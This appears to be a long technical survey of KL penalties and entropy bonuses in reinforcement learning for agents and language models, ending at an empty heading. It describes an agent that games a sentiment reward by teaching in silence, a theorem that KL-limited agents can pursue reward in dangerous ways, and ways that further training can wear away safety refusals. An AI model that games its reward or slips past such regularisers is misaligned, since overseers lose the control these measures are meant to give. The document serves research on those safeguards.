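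More data helps only by covering events that had never happened before. Once the data include what people do after E, the agent needs a different event that has never happened, and Δ rises if that event takes more bits to describe. But there is always another simple event still to come. For example, the clock reaching a certain step is an event, and some very distant steps have short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is log log t, which rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 as t goes from a million to a trillion. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

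How much this matters depends on Δ, and the theorem doesn't give its value for any real system. If Δ were 2,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee only that the KL divergence is at most 1,386 nats, which is too loose a bound to tell us much about an agent limited to 20 nats. The theorem also proves only that such a policy exists, so training might not find it. The policy is dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward requires doing something bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume.

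Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, instead of KL divergence makes the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If designers limit it to 1 per cent, the agent can do something forbidden almost 1 per cent of the time, even if the reference is the trusted person and never does it. A KL limit would prevent this, because it rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

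### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model for the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

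The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, its network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the agent's proposed probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a mediocre score of 0.5. But silent turns are short, so more of them fit into the conversation. For example, if a normal exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 10 tokens, the agent earns 12 over 240 tokens by staying silent, compared with 5.4 by talking. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more turns.

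After a few empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added little to the KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent. The agent still used almost all of the 10 nats to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the first teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points:

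| Teachers compared | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent and untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

These results come from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others, so the 10-nat figures describe only agents that succeeded in raising the reward.

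A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. But this is their judgement, as they did not count such conversations in the training data.

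They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A longer conversation leaves more tokens after the agent switches to silence, so a lower per-token average doesn't make it safer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) also limits the divergence over a whole text, but to reduce copyright risk. Its reference model was trained only on permissively licensed text, so the designers know more about what it has not learned.

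The experiment supports only part of the argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, the reward-maximising policy is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for an unrelated reason, so the experiment doesn't confirm the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Cohen and colleagues consider their models and training too weak to show the full failure. They also didn't vary how much data the imitator had learned from, so the experiment doesn't test how slowly more data helps.

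A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which a small change to a picture fools a classifier. The commenter suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. A summary of a silent lesson would look strange, but someone would have to test whether the reference model would also assign it a low probability.

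### When the reference policy is too certain

An imitator can also leave too little probability for actions it has not seen. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that start from a few expert demonstrations and improve by trial and error, with a KL penalty towards an imitation of the expert. The imitator is a network that outputs a bell curve over motor commands. The curve's standard deviation shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, so the network gave the narrowest range of commands where it had no data.

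If the agent's own bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the agent's policy has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 and its mean differs from the imitator's by 0.5. If the imitator's standard deviation σ₀ is 0.5, the divergence is 1.6 nats. At 0.05 it is 51 nats, and at 0.01 it is about 1,300. The penalty then outweighs the task reward and pulls the agent towards the imitator's guess, even where that guess is poor.

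To test whether the narrow spread causes the harm, Rudner and colleagues took an imitator whose average actions earned 60 per cent of the best possible score and changed only its variance, σ₀², to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew enormously, and the agents learned slowly, unstably or not at all. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the software to handle.

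Their remedy is to imitate with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain away from its data. They tested it on a simulated hand that had to open a door. All the imitators had the same average actions, which opened the door about 80 per cent of the time, and differed only in their variance. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time. Those trained with variance from ensembles of networks or another common method succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and later got worse. A lower limit of about 0.01 on the variance did not fix these methods, because the penalty has to weaken where the imitator's guesses are poor.

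The Gaussian process takes 47 seconds per round of training instead of 12 on a task with 15,000 data points. Its running time grows with the square of the number of points, so it is impractical for the amount of text used to train a language model. Language models have a related problem. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that a fixed reference holds training back when the model needs to change a lot, but that removing the penalty risks incoherent text.

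A KL penalty therefore works well only if the reference policy's uncertainty is well judged, and even then the penalty isn't necessarily safe. Rudner and colleagues want the imitator to be unsure in unfamiliar situations so that the agent can explore there. In the theorem, that freedom also lets an agent maximise reward in ways that no trusted person would. A simulated robot can make mistakes without doing much harm, but where a mistake could be serious, the agent needs a way to stop and ask.

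### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the person acts, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis gives the person a 70 per cent chance of going left and 30 per cent of going right, and another gives 20 per cent for left and 80 per cent for right. The imitator goes left with a probability of 20 per cent, goes right with 30 per cent, and asks the person to choose with the remaining 50 per cent.

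If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. It follows that

KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person)

so an agent that stays within a budget measured from the imitator also stays within it measured from the person. In the button example, the set would include the true hypothesis that the person never presses the button. The imitator would then give pressing it a probability of zero, and any finite budget would forbid it.

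A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier hypotheses. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the cubes of the probability of asking have a finite sum over all time, so that probability shrinks towards zero. But their upper limit on the sum can be enormous. It is about 5 × 10³¹ with two actions, w at one in a million and α = w/100.

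An imitator did much better in a toy example than this limit suggests. It had about half a million hypotheses about a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. But its hypotheses included the true one, which is hard to arrange when imitating a real person.

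Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. It would need to keep track of every plausible account of how people act, but ordinary training produces a single network with one set of predictions. An ensemble of networks might represent these accounts, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. The ensembles in the door-opening experiment gave poor estimates of their own uncertainty, which is a reason for caution.

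*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. It draws an answer from one of several models and is more likely to keep it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it keeps nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. The designer chooses a number s, and the risk of an unsafe answer is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which those are. But even harmless language models may favor very different answers, and then the method often gives no answer.

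Methods like these can also block useful actions that people would not think of. On the LessWrong page, one reader argued that imitation need not be more restrictive than rewards, because anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards extend further, because a person can reasonably reward an agent for curing malaria even if the agent takes steps that the person would not take.

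*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL penalty and uses the theorem's reasoning to make an agent cautious. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a reward of −L. Just as an imitator can't rule out that people will start maximising reward after an unprecedented event, this agent can't rule out that such an event will bring −L forever. If L is 1,999, a 0.1 per cent probability of that outcome lowers the expected value of carrying on from 1 to −1, and a trusted mentor then takes over.

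Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the agent never brings about a given simple event before one of its mentors does. If the event is a catastrophe that the mentors would always avoid, the agent avoids it too. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L that the proof requires. The agent also avoids unprecedented successes, and it might build a successor without the same restriction. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments with approximate versions to future work.

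## What does a KL penalty preserve of the starting model, and what is lost?

Designers also rely on the KL penalty to protect what the starting model already does well, including the variety of its answers. Yet models trained with the penalty often give only one or a few kinds of answer, which researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often causes this. With common settings, the policy that maximizes the objective gives a narrow range of answers, so even perfect training would lead to mode collapse.

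### A narrow target

The formula for the best policy implies that equally rewarded answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the reference model. If the reference model favors one of two equally good answers by 9 to 1, the best policy does too, and lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, doesn't change that ratio.

If the rewards differ, small gaps have large effects. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 0.05, and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. Suppose the rarer of the two answers scores 0.1 higher:

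| β | Share of the rarer answer among the two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

Two good answers are both common only in a narrow range of β, the weight on the KL penalty. For a simulation with 100 possible answers, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preference between the two should flip at β = 0.132. When they ran it, the preference flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

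With pass-or-fail rewards, however, the best policy keeps all the reference model's variety among correct answers. In this case, the formula explains why training adds no variety, but not why variety disappears. In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. The best policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured.

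### Why training can narrow the answers further

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss to the way training maximises expected reward. They study a simple policy with one adjustable number for each possible outcome. Raising an outcome's number makes it more likely. Training changes the number for outcome i at the rate

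pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the outcome's probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The probability appears because the policy learns from an outcome only when it samples it, so common outcomes get more updates.

Suppose the policy gives one correct answer 45 per cent of the time, another 5 per cent, and a wrong answer 50 per cent. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the first answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.225 and the second's at 0.025, so the gap between them widens although their rewards are equal. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 9:1 to about 80:1.

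Sinha and colleagues write that this holds with or without a KL penalty. That conflicts with the formula for the best policy, and the formula is right, because their proof contains no penalty term and adding one gives training an optimum at which the ratio is still 9 to 1. But their analysis does show how training can move away from that ratio before it reaches the optimum. At β = 0.001 the penalty pulls the policy back towards the ratio only weakly, so a run may lose the rarer answer before the penalty has much effect.

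Sampling noise also reduces variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Real updates use a limited sample, so the factors differ by chance. Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 50 per cent, and an update is equally likely to shift them to 60/40 or 40/60. Each answer's average probability stays at 50 per cent, but either shift lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and these losses accumulate over many updates.

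Huang and colleagues tested this by giving every answer the same reward, and the entropy still fell. It fell even when every answer received −1, although training then most often pushed the model away from its common answers.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to write a path between two points in a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training problems, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling. Eventually it wrote only one path for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

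They prove that once the model makes no more mistakes, further updates on average never bring it closer to an even spread over the valid next steps. Their algorithm rewards correct paths without subtracting the average reward. GRPO subtracts that average, so it would get no signal from the reward at this stage.

With a KL penalty, the model kept many different paths, but its training accuracy stayed lower. A stronger penalty increased the variety and lowered the accuracy further. The theory gives the probability of a next step k as

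π(k) ∝ π₀(k) exp(v(k)/β)

where v(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out valid. Suppose the starting model gives the only valid step a probability of 1 per cent, that step always leads to success, and the others always fail. At β = 0.1, the trained model takes it 99.6 per cent of the time, but at β = 0.5 only 7 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is already reasonably capable and can hold back a weak one.

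### Does reversing the KL divergence help?

The standard penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is called reverse KL, and KL(π₀‖π) is called forward KL. Many researchers expect forward KL to preserve variety better because, when a single-peaked curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL spreads the curve over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because the curve can't match both peaks. A language model can represent many peaks at once, so how much variety it keeps depends on which distribution the whole objective favours.

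With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so their ratio again stays as it was. Take the policy with two correct answers at 45 and 5 per cent and a wrong answer at 50 per cent, now as the reference model, with β = 0.1. Reverse KL gives 90, 10 and 0.005 per cent. Forward KL gives 86, 9.5 and 4.8 per cent. It keeps the same 9-to-1 ratio and about a thousand times as many wrong answers.

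The direction of the KL penalty matters more when rewards differ. Suppose two answers are equally common under the reference model, one earns 1 and the other 0.9, and β is 0.001. Reverse KL leaves the lower-scoring answer with a probability of about one in 10⁴³. Forward KL leaves it with one in 200, so the model still gives the higher-scoring answer 99.5 per cent of the time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) still blame reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They describe GRPO as using reverse KL to match a target that contains only the highest-scoring answer. If so, matching that target with forward KL would make the model just as narrow. Their method gives each group of sampled answers a softer target, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/α), and measures the mismatch by squared error, not forward KL. On hard optimisation problems written as text, it scored 43.9 per cent on a measure of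 solution quality, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO. Because the method changes both the target and the way of matching it, this result can't show that the direction of the divergence caused the gain.

*SAGE* gives a more direct comparison, measuring variety by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 20 per cent of attempts, so that its pass@1 is 20 per cent and its pass@16 is 97 per cent. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 50 per cent but pass@16 falls to 50 per cent.

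The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its results over three mathematics tests:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| No KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| Reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| Forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |

Forward KL scored about one point higher when the model had 256 attempts at each problem (pass@256), but no higher when it had one. This is weak evidence, because pass@256 scores on individual tests often varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. Pass@k also measures variety only indirectly. It counts solved problems, so a model that can write ten different proofs of a theorem scores no better than one that reliably writes the same proof.

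### Changing the reward or the reference

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the best policy gives every good answer the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z in each batch that the reference model finds most likely. Every answer y that scores above a threshold then receives

r(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

In the 9-to-1 example with β = 0.05, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.11, which is just enough to offset its lower probability under the reference model.

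With MARA, the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs of the random-number experiment, and it was correct as often as in the ordinary runs. The gains on other tasks were modest. A chat model trained on creative questions was scored with a reward model it hadn't trained on. It scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The forward version gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO 4.0, but a measure based on meaning showed no gain in variety over GRPO. In drug discovery, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and the existing method found 6,569, with similar structural variety.

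MARA also loses some of the penalty's protection. Among answers above the threshold, an answer's probability under the best policy no longer depends on its probability under the reference model. If a checker accepts a trick that the reference model would use once in a million attempts, the trick becomes as likely as the most common honest solution, provided that training samples it at all. Because each exact text above the threshold is equally likely, a solution with 1,000 possible wordings is 1,000 times as common as one with a single wording.

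Sinha and colleagues even out outcomes instead of texts. They divide each reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. If 14 of 16 correct answers reach one outcome and 2 reach another, their rewards become 1.14 and 8, so both outcomes earn 16 in total. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers researchers can list in full. The figures show the share of valid answers that a 4-billion-parameter model found:

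| Puzzle | GRPO | With scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 61% |

All these runs had a KL penalty towards the starting model, so the penalty alone did not preserve much variety. The method needs a program that recognises when two answers amount to the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for essays.

Huang and colleagues want to keep the starting model's ratio of probabilities among correct answers, so they penalise only changes in that ratio. Each correct answer's penalty is its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio of the correct answers in its group, multiplied by β. Wrong answers get no penalty. If two correct answers have log-ratios of 2 and 1, the ordinary penalty subtracts 2β and β from their rewards. The new one subtracts 0.5β from the first reward and adds 0.5β to the second, so the model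 can make both answers more common with no net penalty.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, this conditional penalty preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty and allowed consistently higher accuracy. Models trained with no penalty did better on problems like those in training, but their performance collapsed on a much harder set.

An entropy bonus does change the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a KL weight of β and an entropy weight of η, the best policy is

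π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β+η))

If the KL penalty and the entropy bonus have equal weights, the exponent on the starting model's distribution π₀ is one half, so a ratio of 9 to 1 between two equally rewarded answers becomes 3 to 1. If the reward doesn't penalise an incoherent answer, odds of a million to one against it become a thousand to one, which makes it far more common.

*SAGE* instead raises the reference model's probabilities at points where the model is unsure what to write next. This averaged 28.4 per cent at pass@1 and 72.9 per cent at pass@256, the highest in its comparison.

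### Skills outside the training task

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found larger benefits from forward KL, but they used it differently. Before training, they had the starting model attempt each problem eight times, then put the problems it nearly always solved in an easier set and the rest in a harder set. They trained the model for reward on the harder set, with no KL penalty. On the easier set, they gave no reward and used a forward KL term as a form of rehearsal, training the model to keep giving the starting model's correct answers.

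They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries from a collection called Bird. They then tested it on Bird, on a second collection called Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. "Single answer" means that the model always picks its most likely next token, and the mathematics column averages pass@k scores with k from 8 to 64:

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
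|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL as rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety. Their results on Bird don't support this, because reverse KL did better than no penalty and as well as forward KL. But after training on database queries, the model with reverse KL had lost more of its mathematical ability than the model with no penalty, while rehearsal preserved it.

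This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues, whose formula describes a model that receives both a reward and a penalty on the same problem. On a rehearsed problem the model receives no reward, so its best policy is to reproduce the starting model's correct answers with the same variety.

Setting the easy problems aside doesn't explain the benefit, which depends on how heavily the divergence is weighted. In a version of the method with a related, symmetric divergence, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1 per cent, about the same as GRPO, to 72.4 per cent. Using every problem for both reward and rehearsal raised pass@16 to 76.6 per cent, slightly above the starting model, but the accuracy of a single answer fell to 57.4 per cent, below GRPO.

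It is less clear why rehearsing database queries should protect mathematical ability. Both KL terms were computed only on database prompts, so neither compared the models on mathematics problems. Rehearsal may keep the network's parameters closer to values that preserve its other skills, but these experiments don't test that.

Training without a penalty doesn't always cause such losses. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning on text with no KL penalty preserved or improved the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions. The Mistral team trained on mathematics and programming, whereas Li and colleagues trained a small model on a single kind of task. Either the narrower training or the different model could explain the greater forgetting.

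### Safety training

Further training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A KL penalty can protect this tendency directly only if it is computed on such requests. If a company trains a model only on database queries, the penalty doesn't measure any change in how the model answers dangerous requests. The loss of mathematical ability under reverse KL shows that a penalty on one kind of prompt can fail to protect behaviour on another.

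Even on the relevant prompts, an occasional failure adds little divergence. Suppose the reference model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and the trained model complies with one in 100. The reverse KL divergence is only 0.014 nats, so at β = 0.1 a gain of 0.0014 in average reward would offset the penalty. If the trained model instead complies half the time, the divergence is 2.8 nats.

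Reverse KL, the usual direction, is better for penalising answers that the starting model would almost never give. It averages over the trained model's answers, so it gives much more weight to the new behaviour. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, which are nearly all refusals, so it is only 0.7 nats when the trained model complies half the time. A designer who switches to forward KL to preserve variety therefore weakens the penalty on these answers.

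The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which model is the reference. If the reference is a copy from before safety training, the penalty discourages the refusals learned in that training and pulls the model back towards complying. If it is a copy from after safety training, the penalty also preserves any excessive caution, such as refusing harmless medical questions, unless the reward for useful answers is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

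### Reasoning models without the penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models, including DAPO and Mistral's, omit the KL penalty. Mistral's paper, *Magistral*, explains that under GRPO the model moves far from the reference model even with the penalty, and that the team didn't think the penalty justified the computing power needed to keep a copy of the reference model for comparison.

The first reason suggests that the penalty was too weak to do much, not that it would be useless at any strength. *SAGE* reports that without the penalty, the model earned substantially more reward in training but did slightly worse on the tests, which the paper attributes to overfitting the reward. Huang and colleagues' models without a penalty also did worst on the problems that differed most from those in training. But in earlier experiments on estimating the penalty, a weaker one often gave better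 scores, so its value depends on the task and the set-up.

Dropping the penalty also removes the pressure to keep written reasoning similar to the starting model's. In preliminary experiments without language constraints, the Mistral team often saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. These outputs were coherent but unpleasant for users. The experiments don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the mixing, because a penalty weak enough to allow new ways of reasoning might also allow new mixtures of languages.

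The team addressed the problem by changing the reward. They translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and used a small classifier to check the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If all three matched, the model earned an extra 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. This bonus made the model follow the user's language with little mixing, even in languages outside the translated set, and its performance on reasoning tasks held up. The classifier checked only which language the model used, so reasoning that no reader could follow would still earn the bonus if it stayed in the same language as the problem and answer.

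## What happens when a reasoning model is rewarded for uncertainty?

When a reasoning model is trained without a KL penalty, nothing in its objective keeps its answers varied, so an entropy bonus is an obvious replacement to try. Entropy bonuses often help robots and game-playing agents explore, but in language models they have often either changed little or filled the text with noise, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can gain a lot of entropy from tokens that make no sense.

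### How success lowers entropy

Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, and this score is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

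Correct answers consist mostly of tokens that the model already favoured. Reinforcing those tokens makes its attempts more alike, so it finds fewer new solutions to learn from. Suppose a model finds the right approach to a hard problem in 5 per cent of attempts. A group of eight attempts then has a 34 per cent chance of containing at least one success. If training on other problems lowers that rate to 0.5 per cent, the chance drops to 4 per cent.

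Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) observed this kind of spillover in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and counted the different answers each gave during training. On problems it hadn't yet solved, each model gave fewer different answers than the starting model gave in the same number of attempts. By the end, training had also solved fewer of the problems than sampling from the starting model would have.

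*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) analyzes a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every token in every situation. It proves that the gradient of the policy's expected reward is at most twice the total entropy of its answers, so the learning signal approaches zero as entropy does.

### Does a better score have to cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured entropy collapse in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A simple formula fitted the results:

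R = −a exp(H) + b

In the formula R = b − a exp(H), R is the score on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. A model that chose evenly among n tokens would have exp(H) = n, so exp(H) is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each token. The highest possible score is b − a, reached when entropy is zero. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a model scores 31 per cent at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 48 per cent at 0.05. Reducing entropy from there to zero would add less than 2 percentage points.

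Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, its entropy is 0.325 nats. Rewarding the common token until it reaches 91 per cent lowers the entropy to 0.303, while rewarding the rare one until it reaches 11 per cent raises it to 0.347. The covariance stayed positive throughout their runs, meaning that tokens with high advantages tended to be ones the model already preferred.

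The formula's ceiling applies to training that does not control entropy, rather than to the model itself. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy was below its starting level. The algorithm also strengthened the bonus while entropy was too low and weakened it otherwise. After an early dip, entropy stayed near its starting value. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus.

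Entropy also didn't predict performance consistently across tests. During training, its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, −0.15 on another mathematics test and −0.89 on a programming test. Models trained on less data had lower entropy, but one trained on about 600 problems scored roughly as well as one trained on 17,000.

Entropy collapse made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, a harm that accuracy doesn't measure. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. A small entropy bonus reduced this effect, and a small entropy penalty made it worse.

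Some researchers reward certainty on purpose. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) gives a model no correct answers, and the only reward is the negative of its average entropy per token. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ETTRL*, describe consistent gains from this method across three families of models. They also note that it depends on confidence being correlated with correctness. A wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one given with equal confidence.

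### The trouble with a large vocabulary

Take a model that is certain of its next token, and suppose it moves 1 per cent of its probability to 100,000 irrelevant tokens, shared equally. Its entropy rises from zero to

−0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log(0.01/100,000) ≈ 0.17 nats

Spreading 1 per cent of the probability across irrelevant tokens adds about as much entropy as giving 4 per cent to a single sensible alternative. But a 1,000-token answer would then contain ten irrelevant tokens on average, and only about 4 in 100,000 such answers would contain none.

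Whether a bonus makes this worthwhile depends on its weight α. Suppose one option leads to a reward of 1 and each of n others leads to 0. The policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy then has odds of n × exp(−1/α) of choosing a wrong option. At α = 0.1, a game-playing agent with three wrong moves picks one about once in 7,000 times, while a language model with 100,000 wrong tokens picks one 82 per cent of the time.

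The balance between the reward for a correct answer and the entropy bonus is easier to upset when answers are long. Choosing a token carefully helps only if the rest of the answer is likely to come out right, so a small risk of nonsense later reduces the incentive to avoid nonsense now. Suppose that a single irrelevant token ruins a 1,000-token answer, and that the bonus works as an entropy regularizer with weight α. If the model makes the best trade-off between reward and entropy at every token, it ruins about one answer in 700 at α = 0.04 and nearly all of them at α = 0.05. Real training scales rewards differently, so these weights don't carry over, but a threshold like this could help explain why small changes in a bonus have large effects.

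Shen's theory also depends on length and vocabulary. Once training has converged, the reward lost to the bonus is at most

α (T log V − log M)

where T is the maximum length of an answer, V is the size of the vocabulary and M is the number of best answers. For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and one best answer, the limit is about 11,500α. If a correct answer earns 1, a weight of 0.0001 already allows the model to lose everything. This is an upper limit and the real loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee that makes entropy bonuses attractive in small problems is worth very little here. Shen also ran a test with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but gave no gain with five or fewer.

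*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which tokens the entropy bonus favours. A small change in a token's probability π changes the entropy by −(1 + log π) times that amount. This multiplier is about −0.9 for a token with a probability of 90 per cent and 19.7 for one with a probability of one in a billion, so the bonus most strongly favours raising the rarest tokens. Nearly all tokens are rare. At a typical position, Qwen2.5-7B gives fewer than five of its 152,064 tokens a probability above one in a million. The same pressure applies at every token of an answer thousands of tokens long.

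Hu and colleagues point out that their measure isn't the actual change to the network. In a softmax model, the gradient on a token's score is also multiplied by the token's probability. At an entropy of 0.3 nats, the gradient is about 0.13 for a plausible alternative with a probability of 5 per cent, and 0.00000002 for a token with a probability of one in a billion. Even 150,000 such unlikely tokens add up to only 0.003. Their analysis is therefore better at explaining where the objective leads than how quickly training gets there. Early on, a bonus mostly raises the scores of plausible alternatives, which may be why a weak or temporary bonus can help.

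### Runs that collapsed or exploded

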